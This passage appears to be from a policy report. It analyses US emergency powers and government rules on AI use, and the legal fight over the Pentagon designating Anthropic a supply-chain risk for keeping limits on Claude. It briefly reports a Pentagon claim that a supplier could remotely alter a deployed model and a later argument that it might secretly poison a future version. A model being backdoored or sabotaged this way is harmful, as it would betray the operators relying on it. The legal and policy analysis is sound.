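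Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the act's powers of compulsion. Title I lets the government put its own orders first in a company's queue, and agencies do this regularly. It also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

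The legal answer depends on what the government would have demanded. If it demanded the existing Claude model without the contractual limits, it could argue that the product was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. A federal regulation helps Anthropic by letting a business refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

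Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear words from Congress before they find a very consequential power in a vague statute. Anthropic could add that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model behaves, though that argument remains unsettled.

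No court had to choose between these arguments. By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported, and turned to a supply-chain-risk designation, which lets an agency exclude a supplier's technology on national security grounds. Rozenshtein saw a contradiction in calling a company a security risk while claiming that national defence could not do without its product. He also noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using the act to "extort American companies". The act was due to expire in September 2026, which gave Congress a chance to narrow it. Congress instead extended it in a stopgap budget law, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation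 among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

### Networks and troops

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners. For radio, any proclaimed national emergency is enough. For wire communication, which would cover the cables that carry most internet traffic, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war. A president might use the section to cut a region off from an AI-driven cyberattack, but everyone else there would be cut off too. The section probably does not cover the computers in a data centre that run a model, because they process information and the statute concerns its transmission. The government would still need authority under surveillance law to read the messages on a network it controls.

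The Insurrection Act, which combines laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1874, is the main exception to the ban on using the army as police. A president may deploy troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, when unlawful resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state fails to protect people's constitutional rights. The president must first order those involved to disperse, but doesn't have to declare an emergency under the 1976 National Emergencies Act or get approval from Congress or a judge. Troops could bring drones and AI systems for analysing video. The act gives them no new power to search people or collect their records, and the Fourth Amendment still applies, though people may never learn that they were searched.

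The first version of this law had tighter checks. According to the Heritage Foundation, the militia legislation of 1792 required a judge to certify that a rebellion was beyond ordinary law enforcement, and it expired after two years. George Washington obtained the certificate before he marched against the Whiskey Rebellion in 1794. Congress dropped the certificate requirement in 1795.

### How courts treat a claim of emergency

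Judges have been least willing to question whether an emergency exists. In April 1861, after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter, Abraham Lincoln ordered a blockade of southern ports while Congress was out of session. Owners of captured ships argued that only Congress could start a war. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. It reasoned that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress, and that courts must accept his judgement that the fighting amounts to a war. Congress had also approved Lincoln's measures in the summer of 1861, which the majority thought would fix any legal defect in them.

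*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) shows the danger of extending that deference to the facts behind an order. The army said it had no time to separate disloyal Japanese Americans from loyal ones, and the Court accepted this by six votes to three. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence that contradicted the army's account, and four decades later a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction for that reason. In 2018 the Court called the decision "gravely wrong". In a future case, the government could rely on a classified AI assessment as it relied on the army's claim. The assessment might look more objective than a general's opinion, but a judge who could not examine the model or its data would be no better able to test it.

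After the September 2001 attacks, the government held Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, without charge, based on a short statement by a Pentagon official. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court's main opinion found that Congress had authorised the detention of enemy fighters, but required the government to tell Hamdi the factual basis for holding him and give him a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. The opinion made some allowance for war, suggesting that the hearing could admit hearsay and presume the government's evidence correct. That presumption would matter a great deal if the evidence were a model's output, because a detainee would struggle to challenge a probability score in the way he could deny a claim about where he had been.

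Even an emergency measure in Jackson's first category, where Congress backs the president, can fail if it removes a constitutional right. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court struck down, by five votes to four, the part of a law that barred foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from seeking habeas corpus. It did so because Congress had neither formally suspended habeas corpus nor provided an adequate substitute. The majority accepted that the government needs a reasonable time to sort its prisoners before judges step in, but some of these men had waited six years.

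In the most recent major ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and had used the act to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that none of the nine verbs listed in the act refers to raising revenue. The government relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

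Roberts and two colleagues added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so that part of the opinion lacked a majority. But a majority had rejected a similar plea for an exception in the 2023 student debt case. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

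The Court decided only what the act permits. It did not rule on whether trade deficits were a real emergency, and the government maintained that no court could review that question. A president also keeps considerable power under IEEPA, which expressly allows him or her to prohibit imports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that a ruling for Trump would have given a later president a way to ban imports of petrol cars, but the power to prohibit imports means that much of that option remains despite the ruling against him.

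### An emergency claim about AI

A president would therefore be more likely to win in court when applying a listed power to a new object, such as blocking a foreign company's grid software, than when reading a new power into old words, such as ordering a developer to retrain its model. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation proposes that courts also presume that a broad emergency statute adds no new power where a more specific law normally governs the action. In AI cases, that rule would protect Congress's detailed laws on wiretapping and tax records.

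Suppose the president who wanted AI agents to compile a list of bombing suspects first declared a national emergency. IEEPA would let the government freeze the assets of any foreign backers, and the Defense Production Act, with or without a declaration, could give investigators priority for computing capacity. Neither law would give them access to tax records or replace a warrant. Tax law has a narrow exception for imminent danger to life, which also works without a declaration. The investigators would get computing capacity sooner but save little time on legal approval. Anyone they detained could demand a hearing, but people the system had only watched would still struggle to bring a case.

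The president would have a stronger legal case if a foreign state were attacking the electricity grid. The reasoning of the *Prize Cases* supports immediate defence, and a judge would be unlikely to fault an official for letting an AI system disconnect equipment during the attack. That justification weakens once Congress has had time to legislate, but the emergency may never formally end. Barack Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in April 2015, and Trump renewed it in March 2026.

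## Which rules bind government use of AI today?

Most government use of AI happens outside emergencies, under rules the executive wrote for itself. A memorandum from the White House budget office governs civilian agencies, a presidential memorandum governs intelligence and other national security work, and a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons. Congress has added some statutes, but they mostly require agencies to organise themselves and report what they do.

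### Civilian agencies

The main civilian rule is M-25-21, the April 2025 OMB memorandum that set the safeguards for high-impact AI. It also requires each agency to write an AI strategy and appoint a chief AI officer, according to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws. A use counts as high-impact only if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a consequential decision, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Each agency applies this test to its own uses of AI. If an official considers a model's score alongside other evidence, the agency has some room to argue that the score was not a principal basis.

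Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. It must then keep monitoring the system's performance and make sure people can intervene. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the Trump administration kept these duties from the Biden-era memorandum it replaced. The agency must also train the people who operate the system and offer those affected a way to appeal. If it cannot comply, it is supposed to stop using the system.

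The chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular use after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The harm caused by delay is therefore already a ground for a waiver. The officer reports the waiver to OMB and reconsiders it every year, but does not need approval from outside the agency.

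OMB enforces the memorandum, and the president controls OMB. Inspectors general can expose a breach but cannot switch a system off, and the memorandum does not give members of the public a right to sue. The Justice Department missed its deadline for the FBI's systems, which suggests that the duty to stop is weaker in practice than as written.

OMB memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neither memorandum requires approval from outside the executive branch.

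Departments can write stricter rules of their own, and can also loosen them. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement and border control, revised its AI directive. Its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. One prohibition stops officers from relying solely on AI output for an arrest, a search or a refusal of benefits. The chief AI officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons for a waiver, and cannot waive a statute or a governmentwide policy. The constitutional rules on arrests and searches still apply. But the department's own ban was simpler to apply than those rules and also covered benefits, and it now depends on one official's judgement.

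### Intelligence and other national security systems

M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. President Biden signed a separate memorandum for these systems, NSM-25, in October 2024. A companion framework banned some uses, including removing human control from the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for other sensitive uses.

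On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". The new memorandum directs the agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also forbids using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance or censor free speech, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

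The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The bans do add little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal and the memorandum names no independent body to look for breaches. To its credit, the administration ordered a replacement for what it cancelled. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days to issue a governance policy for these systems, consistent with M-25-21 to the extent they thought appropriate. The Pentagon and the intelligence director had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

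These details will determine how much protection remains, and the public may never see all of them. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the governance policy, and part of the new guidance is a classified annex. The memorandum also did not require agencies to update their existing internal rules until the new guidance arrived. It includes a standard clause saying that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

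### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public text of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, review by senior officials. It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although many people believe it does.

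That review happens twice, before formal development and before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help project teams through the process, but no major new limits on development, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense.

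Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way.
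- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as radio jamming.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities. An AI agent that hacked a foreign power station and shut it down would need no review under 3000.09, even though the shutdown could kill people. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

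The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the legal review, in which military lawyers check that a weapon complies with the law of war. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent. In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a review takes, so they can't judge whether it slows the armed forces down.

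The definitions leave gaps too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which have scattered and hidden by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected or are now choosing targets themselves. The weapon is exempt from senior review in the first case but probably not in the second. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed meaning either. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was flexible on purpose, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting.

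A more serious gap is that the directive may not cover the powerful AI systems that armed forces already use. A language model that sorts intelligence and proposes targets does not fire anything, so it may not count as part of a weapon system. Just Security found it unclear where AI agents that plan operations would fall under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research group CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would bring such agents within the directive, but it would also send many more software projects to a review designed for missiles and drones.

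NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so as far as the public can tell, the 2023 text still applies.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing military targets but did not announce the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Bloomberg reporters who read the document found a new chapter about future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets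 by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the chapter describes future systems. The document does not authorise any particular weapon, but officers use it to plan and train.

### The Pentagon's strategy and its tenets

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts speed first and aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". In a speech that month he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy set up a board that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. It also told officials to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under that formula, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit how a model is used, and the new board can waive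 many of those policies.

Older guidance points towards more caution. In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets of "responsible AI" on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a review of how well the Pentagon follows them.

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO surveyed ten of them, each from a different part of the organisation, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most of the officials who replied had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. But four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to an NPR story published by KJZZ,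 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Ten projects are under 3 per cent of the total, and GAO did not choose them at random, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. Some projects were also at an early stage, so their missing requirements may only have been unfinished. GAO relied on officials' accounts of their own work, and they may have understated the problems. The survey does establish that such gaps existed in several projects, in different parts of the Pentagon, five years after it adopted the tenets. Six officials also reported that they had identified risks in using their systems in the field, but this should not count against them, because a careful team would be more likely to find risks.

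The evidence on the overseers is firmer because GAO counted all the posts and planned work. The office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April, and that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

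This neglect may have caused delays as well as reduced safety. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that, during the council's break, they ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased. GAO warned that the staff shortage could slow the fielding of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. A project team may have to wait if it cannot get an answer about what the rules require, though Hegseth treats staffing and committees as sources of delay. GAO did not measure how long anyone waited, so the size of the effect is unknown.

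GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a written charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. GAO can't compel it to do either, and the tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are in a memo, which is "not a department instruction".

The Pentagon does use instructions when it wants a firm rule about AI. One on software development, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to code that is critical to safety or security, and it requires teams to record which models they used. On these points, a programmer who uses AI to change a weapon's safety code has a clearer obligation than the officials who decide whether to monitor the finished weapon.

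### What Congress has enacted

Congress legislates on military AI mainly through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the armed forces and often includes legislation for the intelligence agencies. Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. One section requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA, the notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, and it may include a classified annex. The weapon can go ahead at once, and the committees review the waiver afterwards, while they can still question officials or restrict funds.

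Another section requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and another creates a steering committee on more advanced AI. Sections 6602 and 6603 deal with AI in the intelligence agencies. They matter because neither M-25-21 nor Directive 3000.09 covers the CIA's secret systems, so without a statute the agencies' AI policy would come entirely from presidential memoranda. None of these provisions requires a judge or Congress to approve a use of AI, or a person to approve each strike.

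Earlier acts also require reporting. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees may therefore know much more than the public about how the directive works.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill,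 Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206. Any version not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the next Congress would have to start again.

The House bill would create a programme for reporting failures and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, but support for the command looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Senate version would also restrict officials' travel until they meet certain objectives, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. This is an unusual means of enforcement, apparently included because agencies can ignore deadlines that carry no penalty.

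### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds governments as well as companies. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a French targeting system falls under French law and France's international obligations, and the AI Act would not require anyone to assess it.

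Both the EU and the United States therefore leave the most dangerous uses out of their general rules. The American exclusion depends on whether the computer system is a national security system, while the European one depends on what the system is used for. If an army lends an intelligence tool to the police for ordinary investigations, even temporarily, the AI Act applies to that use. The Act also covers policing in general, including urgent biometric identification, whereas M-25-21 does not apply to American police forces outside the federal government.

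The European rules are harder to withdraw, since no single government can repeal an EU regulation. The word "exclusively" also makes it harder to move a tool from spying to policing without new obligations. But a government can avoid the AI Act entirely by keeping a system inside its security services. Any remaining limits then depend on national law, which varies widely among the 27 member states.

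### Which rules the executive can withdraw

The president cannot repeal the defence authorisation acts, and federal statutes also require OMB to issue guidance on AI and agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. But these statutes leave most of the content to OMB, so it could replace M-25-21 with a much weaker policy.

The executive can cancel or rewrite NSPM-11, the January strategy, the six tenets and Directive 3000.09 on its own. Biden's memorandum for civilian agencies lasted about a year before it was replaced, and NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months. Directive 3000.09 has survived for 14 years under presidents of both parties, perhaps because commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons they cannot control. Being able to change the rules easily also helps when technology improves every few months, because the Pentagon can correct a bad definition without waiting for a majority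 in Congress.

The Pentagon can also remove a good safeguard easily. It could abolish the senior review of autonomous weapons without the defence committees' consent, though it would have to tell them within 30 days.

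## Can an AI company's limits act as a check on government?

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, but it cannot change a contract without the supplier's consent. A company that sells AI to the government might therefore keep a limit in place after officials have abandoned theirs. Anthropic tried this with two limits on the use of its Claude models, and the Pentagon responded by barring the company from its supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

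### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the commercial product. Its terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, with those two limits in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

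That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI could do. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

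One operation made relations worse. An Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a mission overseas. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the mission as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The break came within two weeks:

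- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or else invoke the Defense Production Act.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused in a public statement.
- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
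- **3 March:** Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic received the notices the next day, when Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, also emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- **9 March:** Anthropic filed its two lawsuits.

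### Two statutes and an exception for urgency

Congress wrote the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern in 2010 about attacks through the Pentagon's suppliers. It covers the Pentagon's national security systems and defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and applies across the government. Its definition covers "any person" who may do similar things "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function.

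Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under section 3252, the Pentagon does not have to warn the company, but it must explain to congressional committees which milder measures it considered. Lawfare points out that the Pentagon can also prevent judicial review by limiting disclosure of its decision, which Hegseth did not do. Under section 4713, the company normally gets 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, and any challenge goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lawfare knew of no American company that the government had previously designated under either law.

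Section 4713 also lets the head of an agency "temporarily delay" the notice after determining that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency head must then hear the company as soon as practicable. Hegseth made that determination, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic argued that he had not met the conditions for it. The company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

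The Pentagon had some reason to hurry, since it was at war with Iran and commanders were using Claude. But it also gave itself 180 days to remove the software and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. A 30-day hearing would have delayed the start of the removal by a sixth of that time. Even 30 days might have been too long if officials feared wartime sabotage, but then it is hard to see why they planned to keep using the product for six months. A hearing took place only after the decision, which the Pentagon reaffirmed on 3 June, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

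### The ruling in California

On 26 March, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the two orders of 27 February while the challenge to them continued. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the statute lets the government brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). Her injunction still let the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August, she gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

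The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot see, alter or shut it down. Any new version must first pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers. The government's lawyers then dropped the claim about remote control and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

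Lin found no basis for that fear. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards that Congress and its own regulations provide. Nothing showed that anyone had considered milder measures, and the letters to the congressional committees did not discuss any. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

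Lin held that due process required the government to hear Anthropic before acting, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money if warned, but the government had shown nothing comparable. She also held that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

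Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers under *Youngstown*. Lin thought the company's passing references to procurement statutes did not show that he had clearly gone beyond his authority. Anthropic therefore won because of how and why the executive acted. Lin did not rule that a president can never order agencies to stop buying from one supplier.

### The rulings in Washington

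Anthropic challenged the designation under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit and asked the court to suspend the exclusion until it decided the case. Three judges refused on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They left open the legal questions, which they called "novel and difficult", and compared the harms to each side. Anthropic stood to lose money that it could never recover, but a suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of vital technology "during an active military conflict". The judges agreed to expedite the case and heard it on 19 May.

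Because of the war, the burden of the court's delay fell on Anthropic, which stayed excluded from Pentagon work for more than six months before the court ruled on whether the exclusion was lawful. Lin remarked in August that the government had shown no harm from five months under her injunction. This is limited evidence that the injunction was harmless, because the section 4713 designation remained in force throughout and the Pentagon never had to keep Claude.

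On 25 September, the same three judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

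The majority had evidence that the problem was real. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas mission had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. According to National Law Review, the judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" because checking each system separately would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. They held that, despite the missing notice, a hearing afterwards satisfied the Constitution because of the need to act quickly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the judges excused the remaining procedural faults as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If courts reason that way, the right to a prior hearing gives the least protection when the official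 has already decided.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association. Anthropic had not deceived anyone. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

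The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "adversary" in one statute and "any person" in the other. But nearly every software supplier decides how its product works. National Law Review observes that a company able to cut off a customer for non-payment could count as a risk, because it can "deny" access. The definition would then cover almost everyone. A supplier's protection would depend on the findings that excluding it is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and the court accepted Hegseth's findings on both.

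### Did the Pentagon punish speech or refuse a deal?

Both courts can be right about the statutes, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

Lin stressed that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, during which it praised Claude and gave the company a top secret clearance. The private negotiations stayed polite. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same period, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and still won the 2025 contract. Talks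 continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and the Pentagon acted only when they failed.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because Hegseth demanded a contract term and did not ask Amodei to keep quiet. The ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic supports Lin's. The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban, and a wish to replace Claude does not explain why a military caterer could not use it for accounts. The Pentagon may have dropped Claude over the contract and punished the company more widely over the publicity. Lin had to judge all the measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, so their rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested.

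On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The court had not announced a decision by then. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies can still use Anthropic's models.

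### The case for a supplier's limits

Both sides agree that a company may decline to sell to the government. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never questioned the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. On Hegseth's side, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which criticises Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, concedes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. The two sides disagree about a company that wants to sell but also keep some control.

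One argument for letting a company set limits is that it knows its product's weaknesses. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of how these models fail, and that he was not second-guessing its military expertise. On this view, the limit on autonomous weapons resembles an aircraft maker's limit on take-off weight. The Pentagon could reply that it tests each model itself and can judge the risk. The limit on surveillance has a different basis, because Claude might be very good at surveillance, and Anthropic was objecting to what the government might do with that ability.

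The better argument for the surveillance limit is that the courts and existing privacy law may not catch the problem, and a contract that permits "all lawful uses" would allow any surveillance they fail to prohibit. A contract can ban that surveillance even if Congress has not.

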